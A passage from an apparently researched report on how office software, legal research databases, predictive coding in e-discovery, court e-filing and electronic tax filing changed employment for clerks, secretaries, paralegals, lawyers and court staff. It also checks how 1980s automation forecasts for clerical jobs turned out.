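Hunt and Hunt could only infer the effect of technology from job counts, because they found no data on which occupations used which machines. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, had a more direct measure. They used more than eight million online advertisements, from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, for office and administrative support jobs, a group that includes secretaries, clerks and bookkeepers. They counted the kinds of software that employers asked for in each advertisement, most often programs such as Microsoft Word and Excel.

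Each additional kind of software requested in a job advertisement was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance that the job required a college degree, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Technology Adoption and the Changing Role and Background of Clerical Workers* (2025). Most of that gap reflects differences between employers and between job titles, but a smaller link remained when Dillender and Forsythe compared advertisements for the same title at the same firm in the same area. As employers asked for more software, their advertisements also added legal, accounting and personnel tasks. They still listed typing and filing, but online advertisements have no space limit, so a task can stay on the list after it has shrunk to a few minutes a day.

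The second step was to estimate the effect on local employment. A simple comparison of places could mislead, because a local slump might both put secretaries out of work and change what firms spend on software. Dillender and Forsythe therefore predicted each area's software use from its mix of industries in 2000 and the demand for software in each office occupation across the rest of the country, neither of which the area's current economy could have influenced. An area full of insurance offices, for example, gets a higher prediction than a farming area. They then estimated how jobs and pay changed with only the predicted part of software use, and repeated the estimate with the industry mix of 1970, since computers had already changed offices by 2000.

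A rise in software use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas differed in 2007, lowered office support's share of local jobs by about 1 percentage point. The group held about 13 percent of jobs, so its share fell by roughly 7 percent. Among the workers who remained, the same rise increased the share with a college degree by at least 2.5 points, from an average of about 15 percent. Graduates in these jobs earned over 3 percent more. Those without degrees earned an estimated 1.8 percent less, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

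Overall employment rose by about 1 percentage point of the working-age population, but all of the gain went to women with degrees. Outside office support, wages fell by about 1 percent for graduates and 4 percent for non-graduates. The study's overall wage estimate is not statistically different from zero. NBER's summary of the study, *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), describes a modest positive effect on local wages and employment, which is fair only for employment.

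This is the best causal evidence on office software, but it has two limitations. Word processors and spreadsheets were already decades old in the period it covers, so it measures the effect of further computerization and can't be applied to the 1980s. It also assumes that areas with many banks and insurers had no other reason to cut office staff between 2007 and 2016, a period that includes a banking crisis. Dillender and Forsythe tried several alternative analyses, such as leaving out the largest areas, and got broadly similar results.

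The Cleveland Fed's evidence covers a longer period and supports the same conclusion. From 1980 to 2015, the clerical share of jobs (including sales jobs) fell by 6.5 percentage points in expensive American cities and by 2.3 points in cheap ones. Software costs about the same everywhere, but an assistant costs far more in New York than in Billings, Montana, so a New York firm has more to gain from replacing assistants with software. Firms in expensive cities did spend more on information technology per worker. Part of the difference could come from firms moving their back offices to cheaper places, which would produce the same pattern even without automation.

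### What the spreadsheet recalculated

Spreadsheets made it possible to change a budget without recalculating it by hand, much as word processors made it possible to correct a document without retyping it. Suppose a shop expects to sell 1,000 units a month at $20 each. The units cost $8 each to buy, wages are $6,000 and rent is $2,000, so the monthly profit is 20,000 − 8,000 − 6,000 − 2,000 = $4,000. If the supplier raises its price to $9, the cost of goods rises to $9,000 and the profit falls to $3,000. In a twelve-month budget with annual totals, this changes 26 figures: twelve monthly costs, twelve monthly profits and two totals. On paper, someone has to recalculate each of them, and a mistake in one month carries through to the total. In a spreadsheet, that person changes the unit cost in one cell and the program recalculates the rest.

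Comparing five possible supplier prices requires 130 new figures in the owner's paper budget but only five entries in the spreadsheet. Few people would have asked for five versions on paper. Hunt and Hunt likewise wrote that spreadsheet users found many more tables and charts worth making.

Spreadsheets saved time for people who revised budgets and forecasts, mostly accountants, financial analysts, managers and their juniors. Bookkeepers spent their days recording invoices and payments, posting them to ledgers and checking the balances against the bank's. A spreadsheet could add up a column of invoices, but someone still had to enter each one. Accounting software saved bookkeepers far more time because it posted a single entry to every account it affected. Nobody measured this division of savings at the time, so it is inferred from the tasks. Still, it casts doubt on the common story that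 the spreadsheet alone eliminated the clerks and multiplied the accountants.

Jobs that consisted only of arithmetic were already disappearing before the spreadsheet arrived with VisiCalc in 1979. The census count of calculating machine operators fell from 37,153 in 1970 to 17,881 in 1980, and the count of bookkeeping and billing machine operators fell from 67,341 to 37,200. Hunt and Hunt thought that many of the bookkeeping and billing machine operators might have gone on keeping books under another title once they stopped using a special machine.

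### Bookkeepers, accountants and a popular statistic

The number of bookkeepers rose by 68 percent in the 1960s but by only 10 percent in the 1970s, to 1.80 million in the 1980 census. In the household survey, the number grew quickly from 1977 to 1979 and then hardly at all, reaching 1.97 million in 1982. Hunt and Hunt found it plausible that accounting programs on small computers explained the stagnation. This is doubtful for the first few years, because the United States had only about a million microcomputers by 1982 and went through two recessions between 1980 and 1982.

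The longer trend is clearer. Forked Lightning shows that financial clerks, who keep accounts and payrolls and process customers' paperwork, have held a falling share of American jobs since 1980. Together with secretaries, typists and other back-office workers, they held 12.7 percent of jobs in 1980 and 6.8 percent in 2022. (Dillender and Forsythe define office support more broadly and put the 1980 peak at nearly 17 percent.) If total employment is growing, the number of jobs in an occupation can stay stable for quite a long time while its share falls.

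The number of accountants is harder to trace over the same years. Hunt and Hunt used a classification that placed accountants among professional and technical workers, a group that grew by 46.9 percent between 1972 and 1982. Deming finds that professional, technical and managerial jobs have grown since 1980 about as quickly as clerical work has declined. Both findings suggest that the number of accountants grew, but neither is specific to accountants.

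According to a popular statistic, the United States has lost 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks and gained 600,000 accountants since 1980. People often quote it as proof that automation creates more jobs than it destroys, but it can't be checked in this form because it lacks a named data series and an end year.

The supposed loss of 400,000 clerks is plausible in size. The census counted 1.80 million bookkeepers in 1980, and the household survey counted 1.94 million. That gap of about 138,000 is a third of the supposed loss, so mixing sources for the first and last figures could easily give the wrong answer. A loss of 400,000 would be 21 or 22 percent, depending on the count, or about 7 percent per decade over 35 years. That is a much slower decline than that of secretaries, and it would put bookkeepers among the roughly three in ten occupations that Handel found staying within 10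 percent.

The gain in accountants should be compared with the growth in total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 6.4 million construction jobs in May 2025, or 4.1 percent of the total, which implies about 156 million jobs. The 1980 census counted 97.6 million people at work. Employment therefore grew by roughly 60 percent, although the newer figure leaves out the self-employed. If the country had a million accountants in 1980, it would have gained 600,000 by keeping pace with that growth. Spreadsheets could account for some of the gain only if the starting number was smaller.

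The net figure looks worse under the same comparison. Losing 400,000 jobs and gaining 600,000 leaves a net gain of 200,000, which is 11 percent growth on the 1.8 million clerks alone and less if the base includes accountants. So even if both popular numbers are correct, accounting work as a whole became a much smaller part of American employment.

Regulation makes it harder to attribute the rest to a tool. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their financial controls and most of their auditors to report on them, and this created work for accountants regardless of the software they used. Tax law also creates such work. The advertisements that Dillender and Forsythe studied suggest that some accounting work has also moved to support staff, so a count of accountants would not include it. Forecasters should treat the 600,000 as unconfirmed and, even if it is confirmed,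 should not cite it as the effect of the spreadsheet.

### How long the declines took, and who bore them

Twenty years after IBM's first word processing typewriter, the number of secretaries was still rising. Hunt and Hunt had seen those figures, and in 1986 they expected the number to keep rising. The share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46 percent in 1984 to 77 percent in 1989, according to figures from the economist Alan Krueger cited by Dillender and Forsythe. Yet the household survey still showed 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004, only about 11 percent fewer than the 3.94 million secretaries in 1980.

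Some of that stability may come from typists who were retitled as secretaries. Counting typists and stenographers together with secretaries reduces this problem. The combined total fell by roughly a quarter in 24 years, from 5.05 million in 1980 to about 3.7 million in 2004 (counting only full-time typists in 2004). The number of secretaries and administrative assistants then fell by 40 percent over the next 20 years, so the decline was faster after almost every secretary had a computer than while they were getting them. One likely reason is that a computer makes a secretary quicker, but the job becomes unnecessary only when everyone else in the office also has a computer and is willing to use it.

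No occupation in this section lost half its jobs within five years of a new tool's arrival, but a forecast of no effect would have looked right for two decades and then been badly wrong. For support occupations, the record favors forecasts with long deadlines and gives little reason to expect jobs to recover once they start to decline.

Employment held up much better among the professionals these workers supported. The number of legal secretaries fell by 39 percent between 2005 and 2020, while the number of lawyers grew by 8.5 percent between 2008 and 2018. Eliza Forsythe told the University of Illinois News Bureau that where firms added more office technology, jobs grew in the white-collar occupations that support workers assist. A forecaster who relies on this record should give legal secretaries and bookkeeping clerks a considerably higher chance of a large decline than lawyers and accountants.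 That ranking assumes that the new tool, like the word processor, mainly does the support workers' part of the job.

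## Legal databases, electronic document review and e-filing: what happened to lawyers, paralegals and courts

Word processors mostly did work that professionals had already delegated. Legal databases and document-review software did part of the lawyer's own job, so they are a better test of how tools affect the professionals themselves. E-filing reduced work in courthouses but moved some of it to law firms.

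### How full-text search replaced digests

In 1970 lawyers relied on indexes compiled by editors to research legal questions. Editors at publishers such as West read each new court decision, wrote a short summary (a headnote) of every legal point in it, and arranged the headnotes by subject in printed digests. A lawyer guessed which subject to look under, read the headnotes there and took the promising cases off the shelf. Before a document went to court, somebody also had to check whether a higher court had reversed any case it cited. They looked up each case in a citator, a printed index of the later decisions that mentioned it.

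Full-text search let lawyers find cases without using a subject index. The Federal Judicial Center's *An Evaluation of Computer Assisted Legal Research Systems for Federal Court Applications* (1977) gives the example of a researcher who searches for every case containing both "jury trial" and "back pay". The screen showed those words with about forty words of context on either side, and the researcher could add a term if too many irrelevant cases came back. Ebersole's *Emergence of Computer-Assisted Research as an Established Legal Tool* (1977) traces such systems to library science research of the 1950s and early 1960s.

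The computer matched literal words, so a search for "car" would miss a judge who wrote "automobile". *Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, a 1976 article about Lexis, explains that lawyers no longer depended on the indexers' categories but now depended on the vocabulary of the documents. A rival design that searched only the editors' headnotes didn't last long as a separate product. *WESTLAW vs LEXIS* (1981) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both searched full text and checked citations by then.

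### Whether computer research paid for itself

In the mid-1970s the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, put five full-text terminals and four headnote terminals into courthouses. Its evaluation doesn't name the vendors, though the descriptions fit Lexis and the early Westlaw. Users estimated that they saved about 90 minutes each time they used the full-text system and about 35 minutes each time they used the headnote system. For some kinds of problems, neither system saved any time. The Center concluded that the time saved did not alone justify the cost.

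It recommended the full-text system anyway, with at least seventeen terminals around the country, because users thought it found cases they would otherwise have missed. Courts that had both systems used the full-text one three to nine times as much as the other. The plan also created work, including full-time jobs for research specialists in two regions. These specialists would run searches for judges in other cities.

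The 90-minute figure is a user's guess, and users presumably went to the terminal when they expected it to help, so it can't be applied to all legal research. Use also varied widely. One judge's law clerks (junior lawyers who assist the judge) used the system for a few minutes a month, and the clerks who replaced them the next year used it for two or three hours.

A companion study, *An Evaluation of the Application of a Computerized Citation-Checking System* (Sager, 1977), tested a terminal that returned a case's full citation and later history, usually within ten seconds. A researcher needed 10 hours 45 minutes to check a set of citations by hand and 2 hours 26 minutes by computer. Sager assumed the computer saved two minutes per citation, worth about 27 cents at a clerk's pay of $8 an hour, but each computer check cost 57 cents. A clerk would have had to earn about $17 an hour for the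 system to break even.

Even two minutes seems too high an estimate of the time saved per citation. In Sager's text, the researcher's set has more than 1,442 citations, which would make the saving about 21 seconds each. The study's accuracy table lists only 365, which would make it 82 seconds. In both cases, the tool was much faster but still lost money on labor.

But the comparison leaves out the value of catching mistakes. When law clerks ran 1,442 citations through the system, it found 106 discrepancies. Eight of these, each in a different opinion, were citations to cases that courts had since overruled, vacated or reversed. Avoiding one such citation is probably worth far more than 57 cents to a judge.

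The Justice Department hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to compare the capabilities and costs of its own research system, JURIS, with those of Lexis and Westlaw. Once the whole profession had switched to electronic research, there was little left to compare it with. In *Accessing Law*, Krieger and Kuh call the switch an "uncontrolled experiment" and find little empirical work on its effects.

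Vendors have filled some of the gap. LawNext's *Study Says Casetext Beats LexisNexis Research, LexisNexis Calls Foul* (2018) describes a trial in which 20 experienced research attorneys did three exercises and finished faster with Casetext, a newer research service, than with Lexis Advance. Casetext commissioned the trial, designed it with the contractor that supplied the attorneys, and wrote the report. LexisNexis disputed the result. Even if the trial was fair, it compared two databases, so it can't show how much time either one saved over books.

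At least one large institution, the federal judiciary, still employs law librarians even though databases have replaced printed digests. It runs 12 main libraries and 83 smaller ones, according to U.S. Courts' *Court Support Staffing*. Its librarians now spend part of their time choosing online research tools and teaching people to use them.

### Keyword search and predictive coding

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side asks the other for evidence. The side that receives a request must search its records for documents that answer it and hold back any that are privileged, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. In e-discovery the records are electronic, and by the 2000s a large company might have to search millions of emails and files.

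Keyword search was the first way to reduce the number of documents people had to read. Lawyers chose a list of terms, software selected every document that contained at least one, and people read the selection. Like full-text legal research, this method missed relevant documents that used different words. The problem was worse in emails, where people misspell names and refer to things indirectly.

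Predictive coding starts from examples instead of a list of words. An experienced lawyer labels a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which features go with each label. It then labels more documents, and the lawyer corrects its mistakes. This repeats until its labels match the lawyer's at an agreed rate, such as 95 percent, and then the software labels the whole collection.

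Agreement alone is a poor test, because relevant documents are usually rare. Suppose a company has a million documents, of which 20,000 are relevant. A program that marks every document irrelevant agrees with a perfect reviewer 98 percent of the time and finds nothing. A useful program might mark 30,000 documents as relevant and be right about 16,000 of them. Its recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, is 80 percent (16,000 ÷ 20,000). Its precision, the share of its selections that are relevant, is 53 percent (16,000 ÷ 30,000). Yet it agrees with the perfect reviewer 98.2 percent of the time, barely more often than the program that finds nothing.

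At 50 documents an hour, people would need 20,000 hours to read a million documents, but only 600 hours if software narrowed the set to 30,000. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack published research showing that review with such software could be both more effective and more efficient than having people read everything.

That March, The New York Times ran an article by John Markoff headlined "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Mike Lynch, whose company Autonomy sold e-discovery software, told Markoff that one lawyer would be enough for work that had once needed 500, and that the American legal sector would probably employ fewer people.

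In a 2013 survey of large law firms by the Cowen Group, an advisory company, 77 percent said they had used predictive coding software on at least a tenth of their legal work that year, and 81 percent gave cost as the main reason. But Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who studied how lawyers spend their time, found that document review took up only about 4 percent of billed hours. Even if Lynch was exactly right and 499 of every 500 review hours vanished, total billed hours would fall by only about 4 percent. The share was probably higher before clients and firms began sending review to cheaper contractors, so 4 percent may understate the loss to the people who once did it.

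### What discovery costs, and why the figures can't show the cause

Curl and colleagues cite estimates that discovery accounts for roughly a third to a half of the cost of lawsuits that involve it. Even if discovery were free, the bill for such a case would therefore fall by at most about half.

The best-known spending figures come from the Fortune 200, a group of the largest American companies. In cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, their average litigation cost per company rose 74 percent, from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Documents were becoming electronic and search was improving in those years, and people often cite the increase as evidence that digital tools made lawsuits more expensive.

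Rising prices account for much of the increase. Legal prices rose by about 4.6 percent a year from 2002 to 2008, and eight years at that rate would raise the cost of the same work by 43 percent. The remaining increase is about 22 percent (1.74 ÷ 1.43 = 1.22). Some of that could come from the $250,000 cutoff, which more cases would pass as fees went up. Companies may also have faced more lawsuits, which would raise the figure because it is a total per company, not a cost per case.

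The figures also cover all litigation costs, not discovery alone, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that kept their records on paper. Digitization made each document cheaper to search but also created far more documents. If the cost per document falls by 75 percent while the number of documents grows fivefold, total cost rises by 25 percent. Federal rules limit discovery to what is proportional to the case, so a judge may allow a wider search when searching is cheap, which adds to the volume. The tactics of opposing lawyers could raise costs too.

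Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited for causal claims. The series also ends in 2008, before predictive coding was common, so it can't be used to judge that software.

### Lawyers and paralegals since 1970

The American Bar Association counted about 327,000 licensed lawyers in 1970, 575,000 in 1980, 756,000 in 1990 and just over a million in 2000. The number thus tripled while legal research moved from books to terminals. These figures include some people who kept their licenses after they stopped practicing, so they can't be combined with the job counts below.

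| Occupation | Source | First count | Last count | Change | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Employer survey | 464,300 (1999) | 556,800 (2009) | +19.9% | +10.5% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | Employer survey | 175,900 (1999) | 246,800 (2009) | +40.3% | +10.5% |
| Lawyers | Projections series | 759,200 (2008) | 823,900 (2018) | +8.5% | +6.6% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | Projections series | 301,500 (2008) | 342,900 (2018) | +13.7% | +6.6% |

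Paralegals, who do legal work under a lawyer's supervision, numbered about 40 for every 100 lawyers in 2008 and 42 in 2018. Firms were therefore not, on the whole, replacing paralegals with software while keeping the lawyers, even though document-review software should have put paralegals' jobs in more danger than lawyers' jobs.

Growth did slow sharply, though, and more for paralegals than for lawyers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected that paralegal jobs would grow by 26.3 percent between 2008 and 2018, but actual growth fell 12.6 percentage points short. The shortfall was 4.5 points for lawyers and 3.5 for all occupations. A weak economy could explain most of the lawyers' shortfall but not most of the paralegals'. Software is one possible cause. Another is the rapid growth in those years of outsourcing routine legal work to other companies, many of them in India and the Philippines.

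### The recession and the junior lawyers

The clearest drop in legal employment came with the financial crisis. The legal industry's nonsupervisory employees include secretaries, paralegals and associates (salaried lawyers who aren't partners) below the senior level. Their number fell 5 percent, from 909,600 in May 2007 to 863,700 in December 2009, and was still only 876,000 in March 2018.

The recession explains that fall far better than predictive coding does. By 2007 about two-thirds of the industry's revenue came from business clients, up from two-fifths in 1997, and those clients suddenly found it hard to borrow. Predictive coding can't have caused much of the fall, because almost all of it came before 2010. In 2013, when the Cowen Group found the software in most of the large firms it surveyed, nonsupervisory employment was higher than in 2011.

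It is harder to explain why the jobs didn't come back, but older office technology is part of the reason. The number of legal secretaries fell by about 104,000 between 2005 and 2020, while the legal industry's nonsupervisory workforce shrank by only about 20,000 between 2005 and early 2018. Unless most of the lost secretary jobs were outside the legal industry, the number of other nonsupervisory jobs in the industry must have grown.

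Law firms also changed which lawyers they employed. Citi Private Bank and Hildebrandt Consulting, which advise law firms, published this breakdown of lawyers below the rank of equity partner (the firm's owners):

| Share of lawyers (percent) | 2002 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associates | 80.7 | 64.7 | 61.0 |
| Income partners | 9.8 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Counsel | 7.1 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Temporary and other lawyers | 2.4 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

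Associates' share of the lawyers at these firms fell 19.7 points between 2002 and 2016, from 80.7 to 61.0 percent. Income partners and counsel, who are more senior and more expensive, gained 15.1 of those points, and temporary lawyers gained only 4.6. This suggests that temporary lawyers with software did not take most of the associates' work. The number of associates may not have fallen, since it would have stayed the same if the firms employed 32 percent more lawyers in total in 2016 than in 2002 (80.7 ÷ 61.0 = 1.32).

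Beginners fared worst. First-year associates' share of the hours that law firms billed fell from 3.4 percent in 2009 to 1.2 percent in 2014, as corporate clients stopped paying for inexperienced lawyers. The National Association for Law Placement reports the share of new law graduates who find jobs that require a law license. Multiplying that share by the number of graduates gives a rough count of entry-level jobs filled.

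| | 2007 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law graduates | 40,416 | 44,637 | 33,966 |
| Share in jobs requiring a license | 76.9% | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| Approximate number | 31,100 | 28,700 | 24,400 |

The share of law graduates who started as lawyers recovered after 2013, but only because there were fewer graduates. About 22 percent fewer graduates started as lawyers in 2017 than in 2007, although the total number of lawyers had grown. Part of the decline came from fewer people choosing law school, which limits how many beginners firms can hire. Even so, a forecaster who watched only the total would have missed the decline.

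None of this isolates the effect of software. Law firms outsourced 4.9 percent of their work in 2006 and 7.6 percent in 2016, and outsourcing companies did document review, which predictive coding also automated. A better test would compare lawyers who handle lawsuits, where discovery is common, with those who write wills or contracts, before and after firms bought the software. On the totals alone, e-discovery may have slowed the growth of paralegal jobs and made it harder to start a legal career, but it did not reduce the number of lawyers or paralegals.

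### How e-filing moved work from clerks to law firms

The US federal courts' e-filing system is called Case Management/Electronic Case Files, or CM/ECF. It grew out of the 1996 prototype in Ohio, and 80 percent of federal courts had fully adopted it by 2005, according to Greenwood and Bockweg's *Insights to Building a Successful E-Filing Case Management Service* (2012). Greenwood and Bockweg both helped run the project, so their description of how the system works is more reliable than their judgment that it succeeded.

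To file a motion, a lawyer or assistant saves it as a PDF and logs in to the e-filing system; the login counts as a signature. The filer finds the case, picks the right category from the several hundred a typical court uses, links the motion to any earlier document it answers, and pays any fee online. The system records the time, adds the entry to the docket (the court's official list of events in the case) and emails a link to everyone involved, usually within seconds. A court clerk checks the entry afterward.

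| Task | On paper | In CM/ECF |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the document | Mail, messenger or law firm staff | Filer uploads it |
| Writing the docket entry | Court clerk | Filer, with prompts from the software |
| Checking the entry | Court clerk | Court clerk |
| Copying and mailing to other parties | Filer's office | Software emails a link |
| Printing | Sender | Recipient, if anyone |

Law firms therefore took over typing docket entries from public employees. Greenwood and Bockweg report that 2 to 3 percent of entries contain errors, whether lawyers or court staff type them, so the change doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. Clerks now spend more time checking and managing cases. They also train lawyers to use CM/ECF, according to U.S. Courts.

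In 2003, lawyers, paralegals and assistants in Nebraska described how e-filing had affected their work. In the notes of an *Electronic Public Access (EPA) Focus Group Meeting*, some participants said they had less need for secretaries, saved a lot on postage and almost never went to the courthouse. Others said that assistants had more to do, and that some stayed late because the lawyers didn't know how to file. One lawyer had noticed no time savings because the secretary did all the filing. This was a single discussion with a federal judge watching, so it can help identify which tasks moved but not estimate how many hours they took.

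### Court staff and savings

A change in the number of federal court staff per case after e-filing would be hard to interpret, because the judiciary uses workload to decide how many staff its courts need. If filings fall, staff numbers can fall too, regardless of e-filing's effect. Filings also vary widely from year to year. Civil filings in federal trial courts rose 15 percent in the year to June 2024, and U.S. Courts expected them to fall 18 percent the following year.

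A sudden jump in cases is more informative. Before a change in bankruptcy law took effect in October 2005, workloads rose by 30 to 50 percent in most bankruptcy courts and tenfold in a few. Greenwood and Bockweg report that the courts kept up without hiring temporary staff. If they are right, that is good evidence that the system had spare capacity. But staff can get through a busy summer by working harder or putting off other tasks, so this doesn't show that a court could permanently run with a third fewer people.

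The most detailed staffing figures come from a state court in Orange County, California, which made e-filing compulsory for civil cases in January 2013. The court's study, *Preliminary Evaluation of the E-Filing Pilot Project in the Superior Court* (2014), reports that the number of staff processing civil cases fell from 103.5 in 2011 to 64.5 in 2014, or 38 percent. The rows for 2011 add up to 101.5, so the reduction may have been 37 positions rather than 39. Counter staff fell from 33 to 8, while staff handling electronic filings rose from 5 to 33.5.

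On a cautious reading, e-filing accounts for around 20 to 26 of the lost positions, and the cause of the rest is uncertain. The court had estimated in advance that e-filing would save that many. It had also estimated that each electronic document would save at least 2.5 minutes of typing and scanning. At about 68,700 documents a month, that comes to roughly 2,860 hours, or about 19 full-time jobs at 150 hours a month. The actual reduction in positions was much larger. The evaluation attributes the great bulk of it to e-filing and mentions further savings, such as no longer opening and sorting mail, but it also describes severe funding cuts in the same period.

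A local audit from Florida suggests that most of the savings from e-filing depend on getting rid of paper. McMillan, Pettijohn and Berg report the results for the court clerk's office in Manatee County, where Pettijohn was head of technology. In 2011, taking in paper and keeping both paper and electronic files cost 69 cents a page. Receiving documents electronically but still keeping both sets cost 57 cents, a saving of 17 percent. Keeping everything electronic cost 11 cents, a saving of 84 percent from the original 69 cents. The county could not collect the larger saving because legal rules still required paper copies.

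Software also has to be maintained, and the cost can grow for decades. For *CM/ECF Path Analysis* (Bielen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), a team from 18F, a technology consultancy inside the US government, interviewed more than 100 court and technical staff. The team found that courts had modified CM/ECF to suit themselves, creating more than 200 versions, and that every upgrade was a burden. Users described crashes and slow responses, and the team saw a lot of room to make docketing easier. About 14 years after a major upgrade began, 52 courts had yet to start using it. The team recommended building a replacement. Any estimate of what e-filing saved should subtract these costs, which Greenwood and Bockweg's 2012 account hardly mentions.

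### Filers without lawyers

People who represent themselves have had less access to e-filing than lawyers. A February 2025 report by Tim Reagan, listed on the Federal Judicial Center's *Electronic Case Filing (CM/ECF)* page, found that more than two-thirds of the 94 federal district courts let them file electronically, at least case by case. The rest still did not, nearly 30 years after the first e-filing prototype. This affects court staffing as well as fairness, because clerks have to scan and enter paper filings. In the federal appeals courts, people without lawyers brought 46.7 percent of the cases filed in fiscal 2024.

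Orange County required many of them to e-file, then surveyed people who had done so at least once. Only 14 percent of those invited replied. Of those who did, three-quarters found e-filing more convenient than paper, and only 5 percent had trouble finding a computer with internet access. But 24 percent said the requirement had at some point discouraged them from filing, usually because the process was confusing. The true share is probably higher, because the survey left out anyone who gave up completely.

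### Electronic tax returns

Electronic tax filing spread quickly without an immediate loss of jobs. Americans filed about 40 million individual returns electronically in 2001 and about 80 million in 2007, according to the Internal Revenue Service. The 2007 figure was a little under 60 percent of the total, well short of Congress's 80 percent target. Over the same six years, average annual employment in the tax preparation industry rose from 75,198 to 107,175.

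| Tax preparation industry | 2001 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in February | 162,999 | 237,675 | 166,502 |
| Average over the year | 75,198 | 113,083 | 96,719 |

Employment then fell by 30 percent at the February peak and by 14 percent on average over the year. Jobs in the narrower occupation of tax preparer fell about 10 percent, from 95,800 in 2008 to 86,600 in 2018. E-filing alone is unlikely to be the cause, because a preparer can send a client's return electronically as easily as on paper. Software that lets people prepare their own returns is a more plausible cause, but it was already widely available while the industry was growing.

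## How earlier forecasts of job loss turned out

The number of tax preparers declined, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected that it would grow by 2.9 percent between 2008 and 2018. Other forecasters have predicted job losses that never happened. Forecasts about clerical work from the 1980s and forecasts about the whole labor market from 2008 to 2013 are now old enough to check.

### Forecasts about clerks in the 1980s

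American clerical employment fell between 1981 and 1982, its only real drop in 25 years, according to Hunt and Hunt. A deep recession had coincided with the rapid spread of small office computers, so it was hard to tell which had caused the drop. Academics soon published three forecasts of how automation would affect clerical jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had its own. Hunt and Hunt reviewed all four in 1986 and described their methods.

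Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University published *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* in 1984. They used an input-output model, a set of tables showing what each industry buys from the others and how many workers of each kind it needs per unit of output. They lowered the labor figures to allow for computers and robots, then used the Bureau's forecast of what the country would buy to calculate how many workers would be needed. In the version Hunt and Hunt reviewed, Leontief and Duchin then scaled output to fit the expected labor force. This assumes full employment, so the model could show jobs moving between occupations but not mass unemployment.

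David Roessner's team at Georgia Tech studied only banking and insurance. They divided clerical jobs into six functions, such as input and communications, polled eight experts from each industry about future technology, and then agreed among themselves on how much time it would save. Matthew Drennan of Columbia University extrapolated from past trends, assuming that six office industries would return to their growth rates of 1969–79 and that the mix of staff would keep changing as it had from 1970 to 1978. The Bureau projected output and employment for each industry, and its staff then used their judgment to adjust each occupation's share.

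| Forecast | Workers covered | Period | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | All clerical workers | 1982–95 | −1.4% |
| Leontief and Duchin | Secretaries | 1982–95 | −7.2% |
| Roessner | Clerical workers in banking and insurance | 1980–2000 | −31% |
| Drennan | Clerical workers in six office industries | 1978–90 | +25% to +34% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | All clerical workers | 1982–95 | +26.5% |
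| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Secretaries | 1982–95 | +30.0% |
| Hunt and Hunt | Secretaries | No date | Increase |

Leontief and Duchin assumed that only computers would raise productivity. They expected computers to do little farm work, so their model projected that feeding a growing country would take 46 percent more farmers and farm workers by 1995. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that nobody believed this projection. The same assumption inflated the forecasts for every occupation that computers were not expected to affect, which makes the model's forecasts for clerks hard to compare with what happened.

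### The 500 percent productivity gain

The forecast for secretaries and typists depended heavily on Leontief and Duchin's assumption that a word processor would save 80 percent of typing time. A typist who needs a fifth of the time can produce five times as much, which is a 400 percent gain in productivity, though Hunt and Hunt call it 500 percent.

The number came from an unsigned 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*, which put the increase in output at 500 to 1,000 percent. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies with much smaller effects. Two of them, one at a Wall Street law firm, supported estimates of savings of up to 50 percent, and a third found savings of 20 percent at a research organization.

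A rough calculation shows that the choice matters a lot. The share of work removed is the share of work that is typing, times the share of workers with a word processor, times the share of typing time saved. Leontief and Duchin assumed that 70 percent of typists and secretaries would have word processors by 1990. They treated typing as all of a typist's job, and assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and the rest typed for a fifth of their time. Typing therefore made up 39 percent of secretaries' work (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.392).

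| Typing time saved | Typists' work removed | Secretaries' work removed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 56% | 22% |
| 50 percent | 35% | 14% |
| 20 percent | 14% | 5% |

Hunt and Hunt had several other objections. Leontief and Duchin expected authors to ask for extra drafts only until managers stopped them. Leontief and Duchin also applied the same rate of adoption to every industry and size of firm, though an office with one secretary can't cut its secretarial staff by a fifth. Some typists already had the machines in 1982, so they could not make the same gains again. Most importantly, the model kept demand fixed, although cheaper office work should have led customers to buy more of the services that use it.

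Hunt and Hunt also thought that Leontief and Duchin overestimated how fast the machines would spread, but that forecast was roughly right. By Alan Krueger's figures, the share of secretaries who used a computer at work reached 77 percent in 1989, close to the 70 percent Leontief and Duchin had assumed for word processors in 1990. They were wrong about how much labor each machine would save.

### Which side was closer

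Clerical workers' share of all jobs is a better test of the forecasts than their number, because the forecasters made different assumptions about total employment. Leontief and Duchin expected total employment to grow by 34 percent while clerical jobs shrank slightly, which would cut the clerical share by 26 percent in 13 years (0.986 ÷ 1.34 = 0.74). The Bureau's figures imply a fall of only about 1 percent (1.265 ÷ 1.281 = 0.99). By Dillender and Forsythe's figures, office support fell from nearly 17 percent of jobs in 1980 to about 13 percent in the period they studied, a drop of roughly a tenth every 13 years. The definitions differ, but Leontief and Duchin seem to have greatly overestimated the fall, and the Bureau to have greatly underestimated it.

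The pessimists were closer on secretaries. The Bureau's forecast of 30 percent growth would have raised the household survey's count from 3.85 million in 1982 to 5.0 million in 1995. But the survey's count of secretaries and administrative assistants was only 3.5 million in 2004. If the Bureau had been right, the number would have had to fall by 30 percent between 1995 and 2004, faster than it fell after 2004.

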